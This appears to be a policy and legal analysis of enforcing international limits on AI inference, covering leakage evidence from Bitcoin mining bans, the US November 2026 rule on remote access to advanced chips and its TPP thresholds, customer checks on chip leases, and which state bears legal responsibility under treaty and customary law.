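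China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021 was one of these deeper cuts. Miners compete for a reward by using specialised computers to make huge numbers of guesses, and the hash rate is the number of guesses per second. China's share of the world's hash rate fell from 46% in April to roughly zero that summer. The American share rose from 16.8% to 35.4% by August and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, according to Blockworks' *China’s Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here’s Why*, which uses data from the University of Cambridge.

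*Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) shows that the worldwide hash rate fell along with China's share between May and July 2021. The hash rate then recovered to a new high. By January 2022 the United States had 37.84% of it and China was back up to 21.11%, after what Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) calls a "sudden uptick in covert mining operations". Other countries had gained at least as much as China had lost, so leakage was 100% or more by a simple calculation.

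Some of that shift would have happened without the ban. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share of Bitcoin mining had already dropped from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The return of secret mining is a warning for inspectors, because China's reported reduction was for a time much larger than the one that lasted.

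Bitcoin mining is closer to a worst case for AI inference than to a forecast. The Bitcoin network pays out the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, which pushes leakage towards 100%. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that when some miners stop, the rest earn more, which attracts new machines until the hash rate recovers. AI providers do not compete for a fixed payout. If a limit makes inference scarce, its price rises and providers abroad expand, but some customers use less. Mining machines are also easier to relocate than AI servers, which need better cooling and much faster networks.

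Evidence from climate policy, where economists developed the idea of leakage, suggests the opposite. Their models have commonly predicted that roughly 5% to 30% of the emissions a group of countries cuts will reappear elsewhere, but studies of the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005, have mostly found little or no leakage so far. One likely reason is that the EU gave free allowances to the industries most at risk of leaving. Carbon prices were also low for many years, and factories are expensive to move.

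Data centres are expensive to move too, and parties could copy the free allowances by giving providers enough capacity to keep their existing customers. But a steelmaker that leaves Europe must pay to ship its steel back, while a provider in Johor can send back an answer for almost nothing. A strict inference cap would also put more pressure on companies than a low carbon price did. The European record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of mass relocation, but it is not a sound basis for estimating a leakage rate for AI.

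## When a foreign customer rents the chips

A provider that has reached its limit at home can rent chips that are already abroad instead of shipping its own. For example, a company in Malaysia buys and runs the hardware, while the provider copies its model weights there and starts answering users, perhaps within days.

The United States has the closest existing law on such rentals. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The law restricts certain customers rather than the total amount of inference, but its drafters had to decide who counts as a foreign customer and how much rented computing is too much. Treaty drafters would have to decide the same things.

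### Renting chips and calling a model

When the engineer in Kenya calls a model, the provider has already chosen which model will answer and can use software to refuse the question. A customer who rents chips brings the weights and the code, decides whether to train a model or run one, and can switch between the two overnight. The host knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long, how much electricity they draw, and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally know what the chips are computing.

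A limit on particular models or uses loses its best point of enforcement when a foreign customer rents the chips, because the customer can run a downloaded model with no filter on dangerous questions. A cap on computing capacity is easier to enforce. If the host's country is a party to the agreement, its inspectors can count the chips no matter who rents them.

Controls on shipping chips don't cover either arrangement, because they apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, and neither happens when somebody sends it work over a network. Before November, US export law did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in countries where the chips would have needed a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That position was based on the Bureau of Industry and Security's old opinions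 on cloud computing.

By 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security already applied a headquarters test to shipments. Exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance published in May that this requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200. It would review applications to ship them to China case by case if they met certain conditions, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Oddly, a Chinese company that wanted H200s thus had some chance of a licence for Shanghai and very little for its own building in Johor, yet it could rent the same chips from a neighbour in Johor without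 a licence.

### Earlier American attempts

The Commerce Department first tried to regulate renting through the cloud companies. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to identify their foreign customers much as banks do. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian host with its own American chips.

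The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed the problem by regulating the chips. It would have required some buyers to give a certification that also covered renting out computing power. If a planned shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the bureau would have had to receive the certification before the first chips left, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The November rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

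Congress considered a more direct approach in the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access itself. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill in 2025, told the House that controls on physical exports gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

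The November rule's licence requirement applies to the chips, and depends on what access the data centre will give to whom. Unlike the bill, the rule does not treat remote access as an export, although some summaries say it does. Controlling the chips is safer legally, because nobody doubts that the bureau can do so, but a host whose chips are outside US jurisdiction can go on renting them to anyone.

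### The rule of November 2026, step by step

Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

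Suppose a company in Singapore orders 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Johor and plans to rent them to a laboratory in Beijing. The seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a covered company. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can also infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask, so the seller cannot protect itself by avoiding the subject of the Beijing laboratory.

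The rule's headquarters test covers companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The test still applies if the laboratory signs the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore or Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in these countries.

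The requirement applies only to a "significant" volume of computing, which means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The 1,000 chips in the example add up to 15,840,000 TPP, so the seller needs a licence. The bureau will judge each application on its merits, so the rule is not a ban, but a host cannot know in advance what the bureau will decide.

Putting 500 chips in Johor and 500 in Batam would not work for the Singapore company if the two sites are "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that sites are linked when a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and that a digital link is enough. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered customers from the rest.

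If the host first rents the chips to a Japanese bank and replaces it with the Beijing laboratory a year later, it still needs a licence at that point, although the chips have not moved. US export law treats a new use or user within a country as a kind of transfer. As Morrison Foerster notes, the duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if that company took no part in the original sale. The requirement still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the rule sets no minimum share of American content.

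Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". That is a strong threat to a host that will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a weaker one to a host that is content with the chips it has.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network, because the bureau sees no comparable security threat in them. A host can supply any amount of computing for these systems. The exemption comes with reporting duties, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the rule. The exemption covers AI designed and used only to rank, filter or recommend things based on what users have done or bought. A system that generates text,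 images, audio, video or software does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Singapore company in the example would therefore need a licence even if all its tenants were Japanese.

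### How large the threshold is

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100, this gives:

*990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = 757.6*

A host therefore crosses the threshold with its 758th H100, when it needs roughly one megawatt of power. With Nvidia's newer B200, rated at about 36,000 TPP, a host crosses it with only 334 chips, which fit in fewer than five racks of 72.

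| Threshold | Equivalent in H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 16 | owners must declare the chips and accept monitoring |
| US rule of November 2026 | 758 | a licence, if the computing goes to covered companies |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 10,000 | prohibited |
| Aguirre | about 100,000 | prohibited |

The US threshold is about 47 times the cluster size at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable figure for training, 16 H100s need about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. They would need five years to reach the draft's ban at 10^24. A cluster of 758 H100s would reach it in 39 days, so a tenant just under the US threshold could train a model that the MIRI draft prohibits.

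The threshold is even looser for inference. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. Even at 10% of peak speed, which is conservative for a busy service, 758 H100s would produce about 530,000 tokens per second. At 500 tokens per answer, that is about 90 million answers a day, enough for nine million people to ask ten questions each. More capable models need more computing per token, and reasoning models produce far more tokens, so the number of answers from those models would be much lower. The service would still be substantial, and a host below the threshold could supply the chips for it without a licence.

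The threshold also measures capacity regardless of how long a tenant rents it. A tenant who rents 757 H100s for a year uses 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, while one who rents 10,000 for a day uses only 240,000 chip-hours and is far above it. Peak capacity is a fair sign of how ambitious a training run is, but chip-hours would be the better unit for an inference limit that aims to control the total amount of work.

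It is somewhat unclear whether a host should count each customer's computing separately or add it all together. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing for "companies". If the threshold applies to each customer separately, a host could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies without a licence, but if it applies to their total, the second rental would put the host over it. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

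### Inference and hosted models

The rule covers inference as well as training, because the licence test depends on how much computing the data centre supplies and to whom, not on what the customer does with it. The rule's summary mentions only training, with the stated aim of stopping companies in the listed countries from using American chips "to train advanced SI models". (An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in official texts.) But the background section refers to a level of computing power that can be used for "training or running" such models.

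The exemption for recommender systems also suggests that the rule covers running models as well as training them. Most of the computing in a large recommender system goes into running it for users, so there would have been little need to exempt such systems if the rule applied only to training.

It is less clear whether calling a hosted model counts. The rule covers "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power", supplied "to or for" a covered company, and anyone who calls a hosted model is using remote chips. According to 日本時事新聞, computing also counts as "for" a covered company when the host knows that a customer from elsewhere is training a model for that company, helping to train one, or providing it with models. A provider that rents chips and serves a Chinese client could meet that last condition.

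Against this, a caller gets answers rather than control of the chips. Wiley's lawyers write that the new rule does not, on its face, entirely overturn the bureau's earlier exception for hosted software but "materially narrows" it. Some cases are easier to place than others:

- **A Beijing laboratory rents 2,000 H100s in Johor to serve its chatbot to users in Brazil.** The rule covers this. The laboratory is the tenant, and neither the kind of work nor the users' country matters.
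- **A Singapore start-up rents 2,000 H100s to train a model under contract for a Shanghai company.** The rule covers this too, if the host knows about the contract.
- **A provider sets aside 1,000 H100s to run a model for one Chinese bank.** The rule probably applies, since the bank has a fixed share of the hardware in all but name.
- **A Chinese company pays by the token for a model that thousands of other customers share.** This remains unsettled, but it will seldom matter, because few customers keep the equivalent of 758 H100s busy through a shared service.
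- **An American cloud company runs a Chinese developer's published weights for its own customers.** The rule probably doesn't apply, because the computing is for those customers. An agreement to share revenue with the developer would make the answer less certain.

A treaty could avoid the uncertainty by stating whether "access to computing power" includes access to a model's output. The simplest solution would be separate rules for leasing chips and selling model output, because different companies hold the evidence. The host knows about the lease, but only the provider knows who sent the questions.

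### What Chinese companies rent abroad, and what may change

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News. US officials also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would have been illegal even before November. A location check could detect diversion, because the chips leave the host's building, but it would not detect rental, because the chips stay where their owner declared them.

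AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the research firm SemiAnalysis's figures on the problem and the rule's early effects. According to the firm's data, the restricted Nvidia chips reaching China total more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough power for roughly a million H100s. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Nvidia has reportedly told partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold.

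It is hard to estimate the effect of the remote-access provision alone from these figures. The halted shipments are probably due more to the new licence requirements for five destination countries, which apply even to hosts with no Chinese tenants. Business that companies delay while they wait for a licence may also come back. And a rule about foreign data centres does not affect chips that are already in China.

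SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may move their training home and run inference abroad. The rule's design makes this plausible. A large training run has to keep its chips together, so it almost always exceeds the threshold at a single site, while chips used for inference can be split into small groups. A laboratory could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated hosts and have 7,000 in all, more than nine times the threshold, without any one host crossing it.

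The provision on linked data centres might cover this arrangement, since the laboratory's own software would spread requests across the ten sites. But each host sees only one medium-sized customer and doesn't know about the other hosts, so it has probably broken no rule. If SemiAnalysis is right, a rule that covers training and inference equally on paper will push inference into smaller leases that nobody adds up.

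Lawyers for the industry object most to what the rule implies about past deployments. According to 日本時事新聞, the bureau maintains that its older controls already covered some of these arrangements, including data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user and took more than 50% of the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "significant but contestable". Hosts had relied on the old cloud opinions, and under the May 2026 guidance, bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise complied with the rules could continue. A host that applies for a licence now has to describe a service that the bureau may consider illegal from the start.

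The bureau's cost estimate is also narrow. The bureau expects about 970 more reports a year, which would take 440 hours and cost $16,720. That is 27 minutes a report, which may be enough to fill in a form, but a lawyer can take days to trace a foreign customer's owners through several holding companies.

Governments in the region have reacted cautiously. Two Singapore ministries began consulting companies about the rule's effect on their business, and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Singapore's companies must now question their customers on behalf of the US government, under a rule Singapore did not write. Under a treaty, the host state would at least have agreed to these checks.

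### What hosts would record about their customers

The American proposal of January 2024 remains a useful model for customer checks, because it listed what a cloud company would have to collect. For each foreign customer, the company would have recorded:

- name and address, and the people who control the customer or own at least a quarter of it;
- the means and source of payment;
- email address and telephone number;
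- the IP addresses from which the customer used the account, with the time of each use.

The company would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. If a foreign customer trained a large model that the proposal covered, the company would also have had to report the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chips and the measures protecting the weights. The proposal did not require an equivalent report for inference.

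Training suits this kind of report because a large run is a single event. Thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks and exchange data after every step, so even a host that cannot read the tenant's code can recognise the pattern in its power and network records. The host can also calculate an upper bound on the total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the lease.

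Inference leaves a less distinctive trace. The load rises and falls with the users' day, small groups of chips work independently, and tenants add or drop machines by the hour. Many other jobs, such as video processing and parallel scientific simulations, look similar from outside. Encryption on newer chips hides even more from the host. Reporting individual requests would be impractical because the service in the earlier calculation would produce 90 million reports a day from one tenant.

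Training and inference are also harder to tell apart than they were. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer's software adjusts the weights based on how well each attempt went. Generating the attempts is inference and can take up much of the computing. A host that sees a few hundred loosely connected chips producing tokens cannot easily tell whether they are answering customers or generating practice attempts for the next model.

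For this reason, an inference limit should avoid requiring hosts to identify what a job is. The American rule mostly avoids this, because it counts the capacity supplied to a customer regardless of what the customer runs. Its recommender exemption does depend on the type of job, and is probably the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A tenant could declare 2,000 chips for product recommendations and run a language model on some of them at night. The host would have to inspect the software or accept the tenant's word.

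Customer checks would also have to cover every customer in the chain of leases. Suppose a Japanese company owns the chips in Johor and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company rents them by the hour to an agent start-up, which sells its service to a Beijing laboratory. The owner knows only the cloud company. A treaty could require each company in the chain to identify its customer and pass the country of that customer's headquarters back up to the host, much as a provider would have to make resellers report where their users are.

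Even that would miss the laboratory that rents from ten separate hosts. Finding it would take a shared register of who rents how much from whom, so that somebody could add up the leases across hosts. The November rule already requires similar reporting from exporters who use the exemption for American companies in the five countries. They must report every party to the sale, the ultimate parents, the destination and the chips' TPP. Hosts could file a similar entry for each large lease. They would object, with some reason, that a government agency would learn who their biggest customers are. A reporting threshold of around 100 H100s would exempt most universities and small companies but still record each of the ten leases of 700.

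## Which state is legally answerable

Suppose somebody runs a model that the agreement prohibits, on rented chips in one country, for a customer in another. Several governments may then blame one another, and they could be arguing about three different things:

- **Power:** which states may pass laws against this?
- **Promise:** which states told the other parties that they would prevent it?
- **Responsibility:** has any state itself broken international law?

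Ordinary fraud shows why the answers can differ. If a caller in Canada defrauds a pensioner in Spain, both countries may punish the caller. Neither country has committed fraud or promised the other that such calls will never happen.

### Territory, nationality and effects

A state may regulate what happens on its territory. If an act begins in one country and ends in another, both countries may usually regulate it. Kenya may therefore make rules for the engineer who sends the question, Malaysia for the data centre that computes the answer, and the United States for the office from which the provider runs its service.

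A state may also regulate its nationals abroad, including companies. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. For this reason, Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company formed in Canada failed in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970. By this test, a subsidiary that an American provider sets up in Malaysia is Malaysian.

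Governments have sometimes tried to regulate foreign subsidiaries anyway. In 1982 the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. One of them, Sensor Nederland, cited the ban when it refused to deliver an order. A court in The Hague ruled that the company was Dutch and told it to deliver. The United States lifted the ban that November, after European governments protested.

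If a treaty used a headquarters test like the one in US chip rules, parties could hardly object when another party applied it, because they would have agreed to it. A non-party could still object as the Dutch court did.

The third basis, effects, is the most disputed. Some states apply their laws, mostly competition law, to conduct abroad that causes serious harm at home. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's highest court accepted this basis where the effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The AI Act's rule on output used in the EU has a similar logic.

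Effects within Kenya would justify a Kenyan law against a foreign service that helps people attack Kenyan hospitals. But effects are a poor basis for enforcing a cap on computing capacity, because another 1,000 chips in Johor have no particular effect on Kenya.

A state that has the right to pass a law often can't enforce it abroad. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the Lotus case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Kenya can fine the engineer's employer in Nairobi, but it can't send inspectors into a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission.

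### What parties promise to prevent

Several states may have the power to stop the same act, and the agreement's wording determines which of them must do so. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, obliges each party "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction to conduct training runs" above the draft's caps. The clause covers only training, but negotiators could reuse the wording for an inference limit.

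The draft defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". The word could mean only a state's territory, or everything the state may lawfully regulate. Article I supports the broader meaning because it refers to development within the parties' "borders and jurisdictions". If jurisdiction meant only territory, "jurisdictions" would add nothing to "borders".

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more precise. Article VII, in the text published by the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the convention, divides the duty into three:

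- Each party must prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from breaking the rules on its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction.
- It must not permit violations in any place under its control.
- It must extend its criminal law to violations "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

The last duty covers people but not companies. Suppose the United States has joined an inference limit and Malaysia has not, and an American company serves a prohibited model from Johor. The two wordings would have different results:

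| Who runs the model in Johor | MIRI wording, read broadly | Chemical Weapons Convention wording |
|---|---|---|
| A branch of the American company | covered, because a branch is legally part of the company | probably not covered |
| A separate Malaysian subsidiary | unclear | not covered |
| An American engineer who works for either | covered, if a person counts as an "entity" | covered |

The subsidiary's status is unclear under the MIRI wording because the United States has power over the parent but not obviously over the Malaysian company. Other parties could argue that the United States "permits" the subsidiary's work as long as it doesn't order the parent to stop it. The United States could reply that the subsidiary is not within its jurisdiction, and the draft has no definition that settles the dispute.

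Under the convention's wording, the United States would have to make the engineer's work a crime but would have no explicit duty to stop the company. This gap may have mattered little for chemical weapons, but it would be serious for AI because companies run nearly all the large fleets.

Another clause in the convention narrows the gap by forbidding parties to help "anyone" do what the convention prohibits. This duty has no limit by territory or nationality, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Article VII makes each party apply the convention's prohibitions to companies on its territory, so those companies may not give such help either. If an inference treaty copied both clauses, an American parent company that sent weights, money or customers' requests to its Malaysian subsidiary would itself be breaking the rules in the United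 States. The MIRI draft also prohibits assistance, including funding, hosting and providing chips, but only for banned research.

Parties also have to turn such promises into national law, and many are slow to do so. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. By 2024, 153 parties (79%) had fully enacted its basic prohibition, but only 131 (68%) had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad (OPCW, 2024). Some laws cover only part of the population. For example, a bill described in a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper applied abroad only to Chinese nationals who were permanent residents of Hong Kong. Under an inference limit, a provider could put its headquarters in a country whose law has a similar gap.

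### When a state itself breaks international law

The standard rules on which state is legally answerable are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them. The commission's commentary, *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), describes them as a mixture of "codification" (recording existing law) and "progressive development" (trying to develop it).

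Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct legally attributed to it breaches one of its obligations. The obligation must bind the state when the conduct occurs (Article 13).

A private company's actions do not normally count as the state's own conduct, but there are exceptions. Article 4 covers the state's organs, such as ministries, courts, armies and local governments. If a defence ministry runs a prohibited model, that counts as the state's conduct.

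Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that tells a provider to run a prohibited model for its security service is responsible for the result. Owning a provider does not by itself make a state responsible for what the provider does. Saudi Arabia, for example, is not responsible when the state-backed company Humain sells computing to ordinary customers, unless the government directs that particular activity.

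Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. In the classic example, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. At first the seizure was the militants' own act, although Iran was at fault for not protecting the embassy. The occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to continue it. A minister who merely welcomes foreign AI companies does far less than that.

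These rules assume that people carry out the conduct. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI agents that would refuse to break a designated treaty, argues that an agent's acts should count as those of the state that deploys it. That seems right for a ministry's own agents, since otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by leaving its decisions to software. This rule would not determine who is responsible for the far larger number of agents that private companies run.

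Most breaches of an inference limit would probably involve private companies. In those cases, the state is responsible for its own failure to act. If the United States promises to stop providers from running a model and does nothing, its inaction is the breach, and nobody has to show that the provider acted for the government.

Under Article 32 of the commission's articles, a state can't use its own law as an excuse. If the United States joined a limit on access to models, it could not defend a failure by pointing out that its export statute may not cover API requests. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent something only once that thing happens. A party with no relevant laws might therefore break no rule for years, until somebody ran the model. If drafters added a separate duty to pass laws by a fixed date and report to the other parties, it would expose the problem sooner.

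**Helping another state.** Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if the aiding state knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the aiding state committed it. This rule is of little use when only one of the two states is a party to the limit. If a party sends chips to a non-party whose army uses them to run a prohibited model, the non-party has broken no obligation, so there is no wrongful act for the party to aid. If a non-party lends its data centres to a party that is cheating, the party commits a wrongful act, but Article 16 doesn't apply to the non-party because the same act would not be wrongful for it.

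The article therefore applies only to help given to a state, and mainly when both states are parties to the treaty. A treaty meant to forbid help to foreign companies or non-parties needs its own clause, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on helping "anyone".

### What a non-party already owes

Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides that a treaty creates no "obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Under Article 35, that state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing. If Malaysia is not a party to the treaty, the parties can't vote to put it under the limit, though they can refuse to sell it chips.

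Malaysia still has duties under customary law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The most relevant is the duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures to stop private actors under its jurisdiction from causing certain harms. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traced the history of this duty in a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

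In an early case, fumes from a smelter at Trail in Canada damaged land in the United States. The arbitrators ruled in 1941 that no state may permit its territory to be used in this way when the harm is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

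Pulp Mills (2010) concerned Uruguay's approval of mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The court required a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant environmental damage to another state. The state must pass suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and assess a project's risks beforehand. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina properly, but did not find that it had failed to prevent pollution. Due diligence is a duty to make a proper effort, so a state can satisfy it even if harm occurs.

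In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice extended this duty to global harm that builds up from many countries' actions, and set a "stringent" standard for climate change. It considered that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, and that its fossil fuel licences and subsidies can be part of that failure. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, reads the opinion as requiring states to do "their utmost". Advisory opinions don't bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May calls them highly persuasive and expects this one to be especially influential because all fifteen judges supported it.

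The court also said that states outside the climate treaties have the same customary duties as all other states. A non-party that cooperates as fully as a party may, in some cases, be treated as meeting those duties. If it does not cooperate that fully, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply.

Supporters of an inference limit could argue that the passage applies to a non-party host because AI risks are also global and cumulative. The court considers the probability and severity of harm together, so they could also argue that a small chance of an enormous catastrophe is enough. States must also take precautions when there are only "plausible indications of potential risks". Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

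The comparison is weak in places. The climate opinion is about the environment, and no court has extended this duty to the general risks of AI. The Corfu Channel principle is broader, but somebody has to identify a right of another state that the inference would violate, and running inference on Malaysia's chips doesn't violate Kenya's rights merely because Kenya has signed a treaty.

The scientific evidence also differs. The court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", relying on reports by the UN's climate panel. Experts disagree much more about catastrophic risk from AI. The survey shows that many researchers take this risk seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is or how much a cap would reduce it.

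Finally, nearly every state had joined the main climate treaties, so the court could treat the practice of treaty members as evidence of what customary law requires. If thirty states signed an inference limit, their practice would not show what the other 160 or so owe. The court also stressed that no state has to conclude a treaty, although states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action on climate.

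Due diligence could still bind a non-party in narrower cases. Suppose Kenya gives Malaysia, a non-party, solid evidence that a tenant in Johor is running a model to attack Kenyan hospitals. Malaysia then knows about a specific, serious harm to another state and can tell the host to cut off the tenant. If it does nothing, Kenya has a reasonable claim under the Corfu Channel principle. Kenya would have no comparable claim if the same chips were answering ordinary questions in excess of a limit set by a treaty Malaysia hadn't joined.

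The standard also depends on what a state can do. The court expects more of states with greater resources, and expects states to use readily available technology. As customer checks for large chip leases become common, the standard could come to include them, even for hosts outside the agreement.

### One request and four states

Suppose the agreement prohibits a particular model. Kenya, the United States and Japan have joined, but Malaysia has not. The engineer in Kenya sends a question to an American provider. The provider has licensed the model to a tenant, a Malaysian company with a Japanese parent, which runs it on chips rented from a host in Johor. The tenant sends the answer back through the provider.

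| State | What it may regulate | What it has promised | When it is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (user) | the engineer and their employer | nothing about this request, unless the treaty covers imports | if it promised to restrict imports and made no proper effort |
| United States (provider) | the provider | to stop the provider, if "running" a model includes having another company run it | if it made no proper effort to stop the provider |
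| Malaysia (chips) | the host, the tenant and the chips | nothing | only under customary law, for example if it ignores known attacks on another state |
| Japan (tenant's parent) | the parent, and less certainly the tenant | to stop the parent from helping, if the treaty forbids assistance | if it made no proper effort to stop the parent |

Malaysia has the fewest obligations of the states involved, although it has the most power. It would not have broken the agreement even if its government had ordered the tenant to run the model, which would have made the conduct legally Malaysia's own.

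The American position depends on how the rule words the prohibited act. The tenant runs the model, so a rule against "running" it may not cover the provider, even though the provider chose the model, supplied the weights and sold the answer. A rule against running it "or having it run" would cover the provider. So would the assistance clause, since the provider sent the weights from the United States.

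Japan has a similar problem with the tenant, which is a Malaysian company. The Chemical Weapons Convention's wording would cover Japanese nationals on the tenant's staff, and the assistance clause would cover the parent's money and orders. If the parent is a passive investor that knows nothing about the model, Japan has probably broken no rule.

It is therefore possible that no state is responsible. Kenya may have made no promise about imports, Japan may have had no reason to suspect the parent company, and the provider may have deceived competent American inspectors. Every government would then have met its obligations even though the prohibited model remained in use. Parties could still punish the companies under domestic law, but none would have a claim against another state.

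If both the United States and Japan failed to act, neither could avoid responsibility by blaming the other. The International Court of Justice held that an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each state that committed a wrongful act. A state can also complain without suffering any particular injury. The International Law Commission's Article 48 allows any member of a group to do so if the obligation protects the group's collective interest, as an inference limit presumably would. The climate duty is broader because states owe it to the whole international community, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains. Compensation is harder to get because the claimant must show that the breach caused its loss, and one answer about a machine part probably caused no loss.

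### Which state should answer first

An agreement could avoid much of this argument by naming one state that must act first and explain itself if a violation occurs.

**The host state** can inspect the building, count the chips and cut the power. Nobody disputes its authority over its own territory, and a data centre is harder to hide than a company's ownership. It also gains investment and tax revenue from the fleet. But holding the host state answerable fails in the case above, where it has made no commitment, and gives providers a reason to seek out such a host. Even a host state that has joined may not know which model a tenant is running.

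The argument for holding **the provider's state** answerable is that the provider decides which model to offer, where to run it and which customers to accept. The provider also holds the request logs, and that state's courts can reach its managers. This remains true if the chips move to Johor. But a provider can move its headquarters too, or license the weights to a company it doesn't own. If the weights are public, there may be no provider. Smaller countries may also dislike an arrangement that leaves most enforcement to the few governments where the big AI companies are based.

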